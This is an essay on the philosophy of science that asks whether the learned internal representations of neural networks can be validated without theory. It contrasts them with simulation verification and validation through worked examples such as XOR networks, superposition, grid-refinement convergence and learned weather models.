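# Can the internal representations of machine learning models be validated without a theory of what they should be?

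## What would it mean to validate what a model has learned?

In sciences that work with models, validation means checking that a model represents its target system well enough for a stated purpose. The target system is the part of the world the model is about, such as the atmosphere, a folding protein, or a set of orbiting planets. People who build a computer simulation of the atmosphere start from the equations of physics, so the main quantities in the program have a meaning before it runs, and part of validating it is asking whether those equations suit the purpose. A neural network, the most common kind of model in current machine learning, instead acquires its inner workings from examples. It can forecast a storm accurately even when nobody knows what the numbers inside it stand for. It is an open question whether anyone could validate those numbers, or what doing so would involve.

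### Where a network's internal states come from

A neural network is a calculation in layers. Its inputs are numbers, such as pressure readings or the brightness of pixels. Each unit, or neuron, in the first layer multiplies each input by its own weight for that input, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. A common choice, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The next layer does the same to the results with different weights, and so on until the last layer gives the output. The layers before the last are called hidden layers, and the values of their neurons for a particular input are the network's internal activity. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed while the activity changes with the input.

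Training a neural network starts from arbitrary weights and a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. An algorithm computes how the loss would change with each weight, then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, θ becomes θ − εg, where θ is the list of weights and constants, g is the gradient of the loss and ε is a small step size. This step is repeated many times. The builders decide what the inputs and outputs mean (one number is a temperature, another a chance of rain), but they don't specify what a hidden neuron should mean, and they accept whatever in between lowers the loss. As a result, Kieval writes in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, modellers presume no connection between the structure of such a model and its target, and a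 network often has far more parameters than the data have dimensions.

A very small network already shows the difficulty. Boge and Grünke, in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, introduce the subject with one that computes "exclusive or": the output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and otherwise 0. Two hidden neurons are enough. A staircase lamp with a switch at the top and another at the bottom behaves in this way, if the electrician has mounted the switches so that the lamp is on when exactly one of them is up. Write x₁ and x₂ for the switches (1 for up, 0 for down), h₁ and h₂ for the hidden neurons and y for the predicted state of the lamp. Here are two sets of weights that work:

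- Network A: h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), y = h₁ − 2h₂
- Network B: h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), y = h₁ + h₂

| Top switch, bottom switch | Activity in A (h₁, h₂) | Activity in B (h₁, h₂) | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| down, down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| up, down | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| down, up | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| up, up | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Both networks are right in every case, but only Network B works like the usual wiring. In that wiring, two wires run between the switches. Current reaches the lamp through one wire when only the top switch is up and through the other when only the bottom switch is up. B's hidden neurons behave like the currents in those two wires. Network A counts the switches that are up and makes a correction if the count reaches two, which no part of the circuit does.

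### Readable, used, corresponding

Someone who writes that a network "represents" wind speed may be claiming that an observer can read wind speed from the internal activity, that the network uses wind speed to reach its output, or that some internal state corresponds to wind speed in the actual atmosphere. Researchers often conflate these claims, but each needs its own evidence.

The usual tool for reading a quantity is a probe, a small model that researchers train to predict the quantity from the internal activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a linear version, which multiplies the activity at one layer by a matrix of its own weights, adds a constant and applies an output function. If the probe's predictions are accurate on new inputs, the activity carries the information. In Network B, h₁ − h₂ is such a probe. When the lamp is on, it equals +1 if only the top switch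 is up and −1 if only the bottom switch is up. No probe could distinguish these two cases in Network A, because the activity is the same in both.

Yet Network B doesn't use the difference, because its output depends on the sum of the two neurons and stays the same if their values are exchanged. Large networks also encode information they don't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could reliably recover linguistic properties from language models even when the models could not use those properties for their task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* mentions that this can happen when information left over from earlier processing remains in a layer but nothing downstream uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites similar work on human vision. Experimenters could decode an object's category from activity across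 much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object.

The format of the information also matters. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, point out that the retina's output already contains the identity of the object in view, but in a form that needs much more processing before anything can act on it. Researchers keep probes simple partly because a powerful probe might do that processing itself. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), success with a suitably simple probe suggests that later layers could use the information. To find out whether they do, researchers have to intervene by changing the internal activity and observing the output. In Network A, setting h₂ to zero when both switches are up changes the output from 0 to 2, which shows that the network uses that neuron.

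Whether a model's representations correspond to the target is a further question, which neither a probe nor an intervention can settle alone. Baker and colleagues describe a person who puts on prism glasses that flip the image reaching the eyes. The visual system carries as much information as before about where things are, so a probe trained on it would perform well, yet the person reaches to the wrong side. For networks in science, the worry is that a model may get its results by a process that the target system does not use. Hu and colleagues therefore say that correspondence between a mechanism in the model and one in the world "cannot be assumed", and they treat anything found inside a model as a source of hypotheses that scientists must test by other means. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) gives the extreme case of a system that has memorised its data and so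 fits them without tracking any underlying regularity.

Correspondence can also be partial. The second neuron in Network A tracks whether both switches are up, which is a real fact about the staircase, but the step in which the network subtracts twice that neuron's value has no counterpart there. So a network may encode a state of the target correctly and still process it in a way that doesn't match how the target works. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) proposes a test that concerns only states. Under this test, a network contains a world model if some simple function, such as a linear one, maps its internal state to a simplified image of the world that preserves the relevant structure. This is a reasonable requirement, but Network A would pass a test of this kind if the facts of interest were how many switches are up. Philosophers dispute whether meeting all of these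 conditions would make the network a representation in their sense, something people can use to reason about the world.

Validating an output is much more familiar. A forecaster, for example, waits a day and compares the forecast with the weather. Whether this is enough depends on the purpose, and *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) gives an example from cancer genomics. If the aim is to sort tumours into molecular classes, researchers can compare the classes with clinical and laboratory measurements, and the inside of the model hardly matters. If the aim is to explain how a cancer develops, they need to know which parts of the model correspond to which genes and processes, which they cannot learn from good agreement on the classes. A model can also give the right answer for a bad reason. Ratti mentions networks that can label medical images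 "cancer" or "not cancer" by picking up non-medical information in the image file, and their outputs would still look correct on other images with the same flaw.

### Kinds of opacity

The obstacle to validation is usually called opacity, a word philosophers use for several kinds of ignorance. The standard definition predates the current wave of machine learning and concerns simulations. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of those elements. Which elements are relevant varies between people, since one mathematician may need to see a step in a proof that another finds trivial. Humphreys had in mind computations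 so fast and complex that no group of people could reproduce or understand them.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel objects that speed does not matter, because anyone can examine the code and the logs after the run. Creel divides transparency into three kinds, and a system can have any one of them without the others.

Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm the program carries out. Climate models tend to lose it as programmers add patches that make the model run but have no theoretical justification. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises the algorithm. Cosmologists lacked some of this when two standard software packages meant to implement the same function contained coding errors, which scientists found only by comparing the packages' results. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular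 occasion, with particular data and hardware. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope and corrupt the data even when the algorithm and code are faultless.

Given a neural network's weights and an input, a patient person could trace the response of every neuron in a modest network, so in a sense we know how the calculation runs. We also know the learning algorithm. But in Creel's account, we lack functional transparency about the procedure that the network has learned, meaning we don't know why it classifies an image correctly or how much each neuron contributes.

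Boge separates the question of how a machine learns from the question of what it has learned. The first concerns how training alters the function that the network computes. Ignorance of this is h-opacity, which Boge regards as continuous with the opacity of large simulations. The second concerns which features of the data drive the machine's success, and ignorance of this is w-opacity. A benchmark with simulated particle collisions illustrates the difference. Shallower methods did much better when physicists supplied derived quantities, such as the mass of a particle that had decayed before reaching the detector. A deep network did well from the lower-level measurements alone and gained only a little from the derived quantities, and the experimenters concluded that it had found the equivalent information by itself. They could not have learned this from the training algorithm alone, even if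 they had known every line of it. Boge thinks that w-opacity has no counterpart in simulations, whose builders describe the target in their own concepts before they write any code.

Representational opacity is the concept closest to the problem of validation. The term comes from Alvarado and Humphreys (2017), in *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity*, and Humphreys took it up again in 2021. As Ratti reports it, Humphreys uses the term for both how a network builds its representations and what they contain. Only a narrower part of this matters here: not knowing what a model's internal states refer to, even when every number in the model is open to inspection. Humphreys gives two reasons for it. The representations are implicit, so someone has to infer what they refer to, often with no known method. They are also distributed, with many neurons contributing to one feature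 and each neuron contributing to many features, whereas most variables in a traditional scientific model stand for one thing each. Alvarado and Humphreys also raise the possibility that some of these representations match no familiar concept and are "permanently unknowable", which goes well beyond what anyone has shown. It is hard to deny, though, that scientists have to work out what the representations mean after training, by analysis. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes this point while crediting networks with real scientific content, such as the structure and function of proteins.

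### Three features in two neurons

Studying neurons one at a time often fails to get around distributed representations, because a model can have more features than neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the example of three colour features and two neurons. There cannot be a neuron for each colour, so at least one neuron has to respond to more than one. One way to fit the colours in is to give them directions 120 degrees apart in the plane of the two neurons, with red at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87). When several colours are present, their directions add up. To read a colour back, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching coordinate of that colour's direction, adds the products, and sets negative results to zero.

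| Colours present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Red as read | Green as read | Blue as read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| green | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| blue | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| red and green | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network loses nothing as long as one colour appears at a time. When two appear together, each comes through at half strength, and all three together look exactly like none. Neuron 1 responds to every colour, but its value is −0.5 for both green and blue. A researcher who recorded only that neuron could not tell green from blue, because the two neurons carry the information together.

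This arrangement is called superposition, and a neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. The account comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by a team at the AI company Anthropic, who trained small ReLU networks on synthetic data. In one experiment, they gave a network five features of differing importance but only two dimensions. When the features were usually all active, the network kept the two most important ones, each in its own direction, and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, meaning that few were active at once, networks could store more of them than they had dimensions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) identifies sparsity and some tolerance for interference as the two conditions for superposition. It also explains why the neuron is not a natural unit of meaning. The architecture fixes the axes, one per neuron, but training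 determines the directions of the features, which need not align with those axes.

### What "no theory" can mean

Superposition is a reason to look for directions instead of single neurons, but it doesn't determine which directions to look for or what they should mean. For that, an investigator would want a theoretical constraint, which is knowledge of the target system that limits what a correct model of it may contain. The complaint that no such theory exists can mean at least three things.

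Lacking a theory of what a model should represent can mean that science has no settled theory of the target. Physicists looking for particles beyond the Standard Model, the accepted theory of matter and its forces, may train a network on collision data without an agreed account of what there is to find. They then have no list of quantities to probe for, and if they find a strange internal state, they cannot tell whether it is a discovery or an accident of training.

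In other cases, there is a good theory of the target, but it does not specify how a network would encode it. Someone who knows exactly how a staircase is wired could still train Network A. Similarly, Newton's law of gravitation relates masses, distance and force, but it does not imply that a network predicting the positions of planets must compute a force as an intermediate step, let alone in which layer or along which direction. An investigator then knows what to look for, but a failure to find it is hard to interpret, because the network may reach the right answer by other means.

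The third complaint, about learning, is that no general theory predicts which representations a given architecture, dataset and training procedure will produce. Among the partial theories, *Toy Models of Superposition* relates what a network stores to how sparse and how important the features are, but its experiments used synthetic data whose features were already known, while those in real data such as weather records are not.

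A field can lack some of these theories without lacking all three. Weather forecasting has an excellent theory of its target, but no theory of how a network would encode it and none that predicts what training on past weather will produce. A search for unknown particles lacks all three to some degree. Anyone who argues from the absence of theory should specify which theory is missing, because the remedies differ. Experiments on the target system help build a theory of the target but do little to predict what training will produce.

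### The sceptical argument

With these distinctions in place, the case against validating learned representations is short:

1. Scientists validate simulations partly through theory, which says what the parts of a simulation should represent and gives a reason to trust them.
2. Learned representations have no such support. Training produced them, and no theory says what they should be.
3. Matching a model's outputs to observations does not fix its internals, because networks with different internals can give the same outputs.
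4. So nobody can validate the internals of a learned model.

The argument has a gap because its conclusion follows only if theory and matching outputs are the only sources of evidence. Interventions on the model's internal activity could also provide evidence, as could new experiments on the target system of the kind Hu and colleagues ask for. A sceptic has to show that these also fail, or that they implicitly rely on theory.

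The premises are not equally secure either. The strength of premise 1 depends on how much weight "partly" carries. If scientists trust simulations mostly because they perform well, learned models are less far behind than they seem. Premise 2 is too sweeping for networks whose designers built knowledge of the target into the architecture, which Kieval thinks can justify some confidence in what the network has learned. Premise 3 is plainly true of the staircase, where the two networks agree on every possible input and no further observation of the lamp could decide between them. It is less clear whether premise 3 is as damaging for a network that has to predict a whole atmosphere under conditions absent from its training data. The next sections test each premise, beginning with what theory contributes when scientists validate a simulation.

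## How are computer simulations validated, and what does theory contribute?

An engineer who wants to simulate the air around a wing starts from equations for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy, which relate how density, speed and temperature vary across space to how they change over time. Nobody can solve these equations on paper for a shape as complicated as a wing, so the engineer uses discretisation, dividing space into a grid of small cells and time into short steps, and replacing each rate of change with a difference between neighbouring values. A computer then does the arithmetic. The results only approximate a solution of the equations, which are themselves an approximation of how air behaves.

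Verification comes before validation and checks how well a program solves its equations, so a program can pass even if those equations describe nothing real. In *Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics*, Oberkampf and Trucano (2002) describe verification as mainly a matter of mathematics and validation as mainly a matter of physics.

### Checking the code and the arithmetic

Code verification is a search for mistakes in the program, and the simplest way to find them is to run it on a problem with a known answer. For slow, steady flow through a straight round pipe, the equations have an exact solution in which the speed on the axis is twice the average speed. If a program gives a clearly different ratio on a fine grid, it has a fault. But exact solutions exist mostly for simple problems that leave much of a large program unused.

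Engineers therefore also invent problems to fit a chosen answer. Jebeile and Ardourel describe this technique, the method of manufactured solutions, in *Verification & Validation of Simulations against Holism*. Suppose a program solves u″ + u² = s, where u is an unknown function of x, u″ is its second derivative and s is a function that the user supplies. The tester picks u = sin x and works out that s must be sin² x − sin x. Given that s and the right values at the boundaries, the program should return something very close to sin x. The curve doesn't need to have any physical meaning.

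No set of tests proves that a large program is free of errors. Oberkampf and Trucano compare code verification to building a legal case, in which evidence accumulates but never amounts to proof.

Even faultless code leaves numerical error, because the grid has gaps. Estimating that error for a particular run is solution verification, and the usual method is to repeat the run on finer grids. Suppose a simulation gives a drag of 1.16 (in some unit) with a grid step h, 1.04 with h/2 and 1.01 with h/4. Once the grid is fine enough, the error should shrink in proportion to some power of the step:

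f(h) ≈ f₀ + ahᵖ

Here f(h) is the output, f₀ is the value the equations would give without grid error, a is a constant and p is the order of convergence. The first halving changes the output by 0.12 and the second by 0.03. The ratio of these changes is 4, which equals 2ᵖ, so p = 2 and each halving divides the error by four. The error left in the finest run is 0.03 / (2² − 1) = 0.01, and the extrapolated value is 1.01 − 0.01 = 1.00. This calculation is called Richardson extrapolation.

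Three outputs are just enough to solve for the three unknowns f₀, a and p, so the calculation tests nothing without an expected value of p, which comes from the mathematics of the numerical method. Oberkampf and Trucano note that with a second-order method, the error on the coarsest grid should be 16 times the error on the finest, as it is here. A mistake at the boundaries of the grid can lower the order, as in the invented faulty program below.

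| Grid step | Correct program: output | Error | Faulty program: output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 1.16 | 0.16 | 1.08 | 0.08 |
| h/2 | 1.04 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| h/4 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.02 |

The faulty program also converges, and it is the more accurate of the two on the coarsest grid. Only its rate of convergence reveals the fault, because its error halves at each refinement when it should fall to a quarter. For many realistic simulations, though, grids fine enough for this check require too much computation, so the estimate of numerical error remains partly a guess.

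### From parts to the whole

Validation compares a simulation's results with experiments. Since few laboratories can run a controlled test of an entire aircraft or power station, Oberkampf and Trucano recommend working up through four tiers. Unit problems isolate one physical process, such as turbulence, in a simple shape that allows very precise measurement. Benchmark cases combine two or three processes in specially built hardware. Subsystem cases use real components, and the last tier is the complete system. The data get worse at higher tiers. On a working engine, for example, many of the conditions the simulation needs as inputs go unmeasured. The strategy also assumes that confidence in the parts carries over to the whole, which is less safe when the parts interact strongly.

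At every tier, the gap between reality and the computed result has several sources, and they can cancel:

true value − computed value = measurement error + modelling error + numerical error

Measurement error is the true value minus the measured one, modelling error is the measured value minus the exact solution of the equations, and numerical error is that exact solution minus the computed value. Suppose a very careful experiment finds that the drag in the example is 1.16, the same value as the run on the coarsest grid. The exact solution of the equations is 1.00, so the modelling error is 0.16, but the coarse grid's numerical error of −0.16 cancels it. On a finer grid the agreement disappears. Engineers verify before they validate to catch such cases.

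The philosopher of science Wendy Parker judges this kind of evidence by a general standard taken from Deborah Mayo's work on experiments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), a hypothesis passes a severe test if the simulation would have been unlikely to give the same results had the hypothesis been false. The match at 1.16 is not a severe test of the equations, because wrong equations and a coarse grid produced it. A match that persisted as the grid was refined would be a much more severe test. Parker complains that much model evaluation is little more than placing simulated and observed results side by side, and she wants a catalogue of typical errors with ways to probe for each.

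Tuning weakens a test in a similar way. Most complex simulations contain parameters that nobody can measure directly, and modellers adjust them until the output fits the data. Oberkampf and Trucano call this calibration and distinguish it from validation. They accept it where the numerical error is known to be small, but consider it only weakly defensible as a way to compensate for a grid that is too coarse. Data used to set a parameter can hardly count as independent support for the result.

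### Adequate for what?

After these comparisons, someone still has to decide whether the simulation is good enough. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues that evaluators should assess whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. In the version most relevant to repeated use, a model is adequate for a purpose in a given context if using it in that context is very likely to achieve the purpose. The context includes who uses the model, how, and in what circumstances. One of Parker's examples is a model of storm surge, the local rise in sea level near a hurricane. The purpose might be to predict whether the water at certain places will pass hazardous levels within 48 hours, and the context is the routine work of forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center. The same model could fail if the forecasters gave it worse estimates of the initial conditions.

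Scientists can sometimes test a model directly by checking how often it succeeds in a sample of its intended uses. This would be too dangerous for a model of how radioactive material spreads after a reactor accident. Scientists might instead check how well the model simulates the spread of other materials in other places, and then judge how much the differences matter. If the tests took place on flat ground but the reactor is among hills, success gives only weak support for using the model there.

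This view distinguishes between purposes that may look alike. A model whose parts have large errors that systematically cancel can be adequate if the aim is only to predict, but not if the aim is to predict for roughly the right reasons. Climate scientists already make similar distinctions. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how they gave less weight to some models of the recent CMIP6 generation, or left them out, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

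One objection is that adequacy is often too hard to establish, especially for predictions of climate in the distant future. Parker suggests trying to establish something easier, such as that an outcome is a real possibility. This is sensible, but the model then supports a weaker claim. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses an example from research on microbes to argue that adequacy for a purpose may be a poor tool for evaluating a data model when the people who produce it are not the people who use it. The same problem could arise when people use a simulation that others built.

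### What theory supplies

Theory contributes to almost every step so far. It provides the equations, including those for conservation of mass, momentum and energy, which physicists have already tested in many other settings. It also defines each variable in advance, so an engineer knows which gauge reading to compare with a simulated pressure and can test part of the simulation separately against an experiment.

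Theory also supplies known limiting cases, such as the pipe, and checks that need no data. For example, the total mass of air in a sealed box must stay constant, however the air flows. An engineer can check this even when there is no exact solution or measurement to compare the run with, including under conditions nobody has observed. Passing is necessary but far from sufficient, because a simulated storm can conserve mass perfectly and still make landfall on the wrong coast.

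Theory gives more support when scientists understand the process better. Oberkampf and Trucano treat any use of a model beyond the tested cases as an inference, which can be strong for simple, well-understood flows but weakens as the physics grows more complex. Even a simple flow can behave unexpectedly. In their example, the equations have only one free parameter, the Reynolds number (the ratio of inertial to viscous effects), yet a steady flow can become unsteady when it changes. They know of no general method for deciding how near a new case is to the tested ones.

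A simulation also needs evidence of its own, even when its theory is sound, because many things can go wrong between the theory and the output. Symons and Alvarado, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, point out that we likewise want evidence of a person's ability before we trust them to do mathematics well, even though the rules of mathematics are sound.

Theory rarely covers the whole program. Many clouds are smaller than a grid cell in a climate model, so modellers replace them with a simplified formula, called a parametrisation, that estimates their combined effect on the cell. The numbers in such a formula may not correspond to anything physical, and modellers choose them partly for reasons outside mathematics and theory. The conservation laws provide less support for a result the more it depends on these numbers.

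### Downward, motley and autonomous

The philosopher Eric Winsberg described this mixture in *Sanctioning Models* (1999). In the encyclopedia's summary, Winsberg holds that knowledge from simulations is downward, motley and autonomous. It is downward because modellers start from an accepted theory and work down to a particular case. It is motley because the results also depend on parametrisations, numerical tricks, useful fictions, hardware and laborious calibration. It is autonomous because comparison with observation cannot fully justify it, since people usually simulate what they can't easily observe, such as the inside of a star.

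Autonomy matters most to what theory adds. If scientists had plentiful observations wherever they used a simulation, they could judge it by its results and ignore its origins. Theory makes its distinctive contribution where observations run out, which is also where the motley parts are most worrying, since a parameter tuned to today's climate may be wrong for a warmer one.

Parker objects that Winsberg's account fits theory-driven physics best and the social sciences poorly, where many simulations have no established theory to start from. Parker also argues that the account gives too little weight to a simulation's purpose, because a detailed forecast must meet stricter standards than a general description of how a class of systems behaves. The encyclopedia supports the first objection, and it is hard to see how Winsberg could avoid it.

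In 2009, Frigg and Reiss made a different complaint, that ordinary models worked out on paper also have all three features. They divided the justification of a simulation into two familiar questions, whether the model suits its target and whether the computer has solved the equations correctly. Winsberg replied that the combination of features was new. Imbert (2019), in *The Multidimensional Epistemology of Computer Simulations*, answers that an old question about a new kind of object can still need a new answer. Simulations can fail because of a flipped bit in the hardware, a bug, an unsuitable algorithm or a mismatch with the machine's architecture, and a philosopher who studies only how models represent will miss all of these. Whether Frigg and Reiss's two questions can be answered separately is harder to settle and has become the main dispute about the procedure.

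### Disputes over the words and the order

Some critics reject the terms "verify" and "validate" for models. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argued in 1994 that nobody can establish with certainty that a model is true, and that good past performance does not guarantee good future performance. They preferred to say that observations can "confirm" a model, but only partially.

Engineers already concede most of this in their definitions. Oberkampf and Trucano ask only how accurate a model is for its intended uses, and say that models of physics can be disproved but never proved. Still, they found that authors in their own field often declared an entire code "validated" after one favourable comparison, so the worry about overconfidence was fair. Parker thinks the word "confirm" invites the same mistake. Modellers usually know that some of their assumptions are false, so it makes little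 sense to confirm the model as a whole. People who believe they have done so may trust it for purposes it is unfit for. Data can confirm the narrower hypothesis that the model is adequate for a given purpose.

The physicist Pierre Duhem observed that experiments never test a hypothesis alone, because a failed prediction may be due to some other assumption, for instance about the instruments. Winsberg's objection is that simulations add numerical assumptions to these, and that verification cannot remove them. For complex non-linear models, mathematicians can rarely show that the output is close to the exact solution. Modellers can justify the equations and the numerical method only together, by showing that they give results reliable enough for their purpose. This position is called holism.

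The Arakawa operator is a well-known example. Early simulations of the global atmosphere broke down after a few weeks of simulated time because grid errors built up. In the 1960s the meteorologist Akio Arakawa devised a new discrete form of the term that describes how the flow carries its own rotation along. This form keeps the energy of the flow constant at that step, which limited the errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing the philosopher Johannes Lenhard, uses the case to illustrate how modellers sometimes choose the equations they solve to cancel discretisation errors. If such a simulation matches the weather, the equations and the numerical method are jointly responsible. However, the example only partly supports Winsberg, because the original continuous term also conserves energy in the idealised flow for which Arakawa designed the operator. He was therefore using theory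 to decide what the numerical method should preserve.

Margaret Morrison replied in 2015 that Winsberg had exaggerated. She argued that past numerical failures don't show that numerical methods are inherently unsound, and that verification is a structured method with its own justifications. Jebeile and Ardourel give the mathematical details. A numerical scheme is consistent if its discretisation error vanishes as the steps shrink to zero, and stable if its solutions stay within fixed bounds. For certain linear problems, a theorem by Peter Lax guarantees that a consistent scheme converges to the right solution exactly when it is stable. An engineer can establish both properties without any data about the world. But the theorem does not cover non-linear problems, which are the ones Winsberg means.

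Jebeile and Ardourel's own argument relies on formal methods, which use logic to prove properties of a program for all inputs within a stated range. Their main case is ADCIRC, a model that the US Army Corps of Engineers uses to study storm surges. It divides land and sea floor into a mesh of more than 1.2 million triangles. Baugh and Altuntas described such meshes in a logical language and had a program search every case up to a set size for counterexamples to the properties they expected. For instance, they checked that no part of the mesh is connected to the rest only at a single corner. They also examined the rule for changing a triangle from dry to wet.

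This verifies a complex non-linear model without appeal to observed floods, so the two activities can be at least partly separated. It does not settle the dispute, because the proofs cover the mesh and the program's rules but not how far the computed water level is from the exact solution. Jebeile and Ardourel conclude only that separability depends on the field. They accept Winsberg's description of climate science and claim separation mainly for safety-critical work. Winsberg has since accepted that the procedure more or less applies in some engineering, such as simulations used to assure the safety of nuclear weapons.

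Lenhard adds that modellers must set the adjustable parameters before they can verify anything, and they often set them using data. Jebeile and Ardourel answer that once the values are fixed, modellers can go back and carry out verification and validation separately. This seems right about the grid-refinement check, which works for any fixed values, but the data used to set those values still can't serve as an independent test of the model.

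### Simulations without an established theory

Only part of this procedure applies to agent-based simulations, because they don't start from an established theory. A modeller gives many individuals simple rules and lets them interact, without an equation for the overall result. In Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, agents of two colours occupy a board and prefer a certain share of their neighbours to be their own colour. Schelling found that both strong and mild preferences led to fully segregated boards.

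Anzola (2023), in *The Theory-Practice Gap in the Evaluation of Agent-Based Social Simulations*, describes how modellers check such programs. In corner testing, they run the program with extreme settings. For example, a simulation with no agents has a bug if it produces interactions. They also run the program with parameter values for which they already know roughly what should happen. If the result is wrong, they may correct the code, or they may just as well revise the original idea or question the data. Modellers also commonly inspect simulations by eye. In a survey of 283 people who work with simulations, cited by Jebeile and Ardourel, agent-based models were more likely to have had visual checks (38.7%) than formal checks (13.8%).

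Anzola concludes that the division between verification and validation suits this field badly. Most social theory is not formal, so turning it into code is unlike translating an equation. To code the idea that people imitate successful neighbours, for example, the modeller has to decide who counts as a neighbour, what counts as success and how often people look around, and each decision is a claim about society. Anzola would leave purely technical faults to debugging and treat everything else, including whether the program expresses the original idea, as validation. This partly agrees with Winsberg's holism, but it still treats bugs as a separate matter.

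Validation in the narrower sense often means showing that the simulation can generate a pattern like the one observed. Schelling's result shows that such a match may establish little, because a segregated city is compatible with both strong and mild preferences. To decide between them, researchers would have to study the preferences themselves, for example by asking residents or watching when they move. They can do so because Schelling wrote the rule and said what it represented, even though no established theory supported it. The builder of a simulation can therefore give its parts a meaning without a theory that shows they are right.

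## Which simulation methods of validation work on a learned model?

Schelling could say what his rule represented because he wrote it, but nobody writes the rules inside a trained network. Any step of the simulation procedure that refers to an equation or a part with a known meaning therefore needs a substitute. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025) looked for such substitutes in scientific machine learning, which uses learned models to predict physical systems or speed up simulations of them. Their 16 recommendations in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* cover defining the problem, verification, validation, and ongoing documentation, software testing, comparison and explanation.

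Jakeman and colleagues use the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland as their running example. A network is trained on data from a slow simulation of ice flow to predict the ice's velocity from its thickness and friction. The trained network then replaces the simulation. To calibrate it, researchers keep its weights fixed and search for the friction values that best reproduce the measured surface velocities. They validate it on other measurements, such as how fast the edge of the grounded ice has moved in the last decade, before they predict the glacier's mass in 2100. Each successive stage has less data and conditions less like those in training, so Jakeman and colleagues want modellers to define the conditions for each stage in advance.

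### Verification without equations

The glacier network should reproduce the answers of its parent simulation. A network trained on observations has no such simulation and no equations to solve, so verification is narrower. Programmers can still look for bugs in the training software. But the share of the code that the tests run, a common measure of thoroughness, is less informative here because the network's decisions depend on its weights, and every training run produces new ones.

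The method of manufactured solutions has a rough counterpart for learned models. Testers generate data from a model with randomly chosen weights, train a second model on those data, and compare its weights or predictions with those of the first. The comparison shows whether the training procedure can recover a known answer. But if the testers generated data from Network B in the staircase example, training could produce Network A, and only comparing the weights would reveal the difference.

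Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, discuss the philosopher Claus Beisbart's more general idea that people are justified in believing a simulation's results if they have good reason to think the program works as intended. They ask which intention counts for a learned model. If the intention is accurate prediction on a test set, anyone can check it, but success on the test set is too little evidence about other cases. A more ambitious intention is hard to check because the model is opaque.

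Convergence testing also transfers only in part. The grid-refinement check for simulations relied on an expected rate of convergence. Jakeman and colleagues point out that for most neural networks, no one knows how fast error should fall as the data or the network grows. There is also no general method for refining a network, and its error often levels off because training settles on a poor solution. Some other learned models, such as Gaussian processes, have the necessary theory. For the rest, they recommend measuring the error while varying the amount of data, the particular sample and the random starting weights. This shows how much a result depends on chance, but it cannot expose a fault like the one in the earlier drag example, where the program converged at the wrong rate.

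Refining the time step can even make a learned model worse. Pangu-Weather, a learned weather model, has four separately trained networks, which step the forecast forward by 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran each network repeatedly on its own output. Forecasts stayed skilful for 9.3 days with the 24-hour network but only 2.0 days with the 1-hour network. In a simulation, shorter steps bring the result closer to the solution of one fixed set of equations. Pangu-Weather's four networks have different weights and do not approximate a common solution, so their results can't be extrapolated to one.

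### Parts, perturbations and observations

Engineers can test turbulence separately because they know which part of the program represents it. A network trained as a whole has no such part. Subsystem tests still work on hybrid models, where a learned component replaces a specific part of a simulation, such as its cloud formula. Researchers can then compare that component's outputs with a more detailed simulation of clouds, though this doesn't make the component's internals any easier to interpret.

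Sensitivity analysis, changing an input and observing how the output responds, is easier on a network than on most simulations. Networks run fast, and the method that computes gradients for the weights in training can also compute them for the inputs. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, applied gradient descent to the starting conditions of a differentiable weather model, which allows this calculation. Small changes to the initial state of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, produced a storm with a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which turned west into the United States in 2012. The invented storm was stronger than Sandy, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. The calculation shows what the model would predict, but only knowledge of the atmosphere can show whether such a storm is possible.

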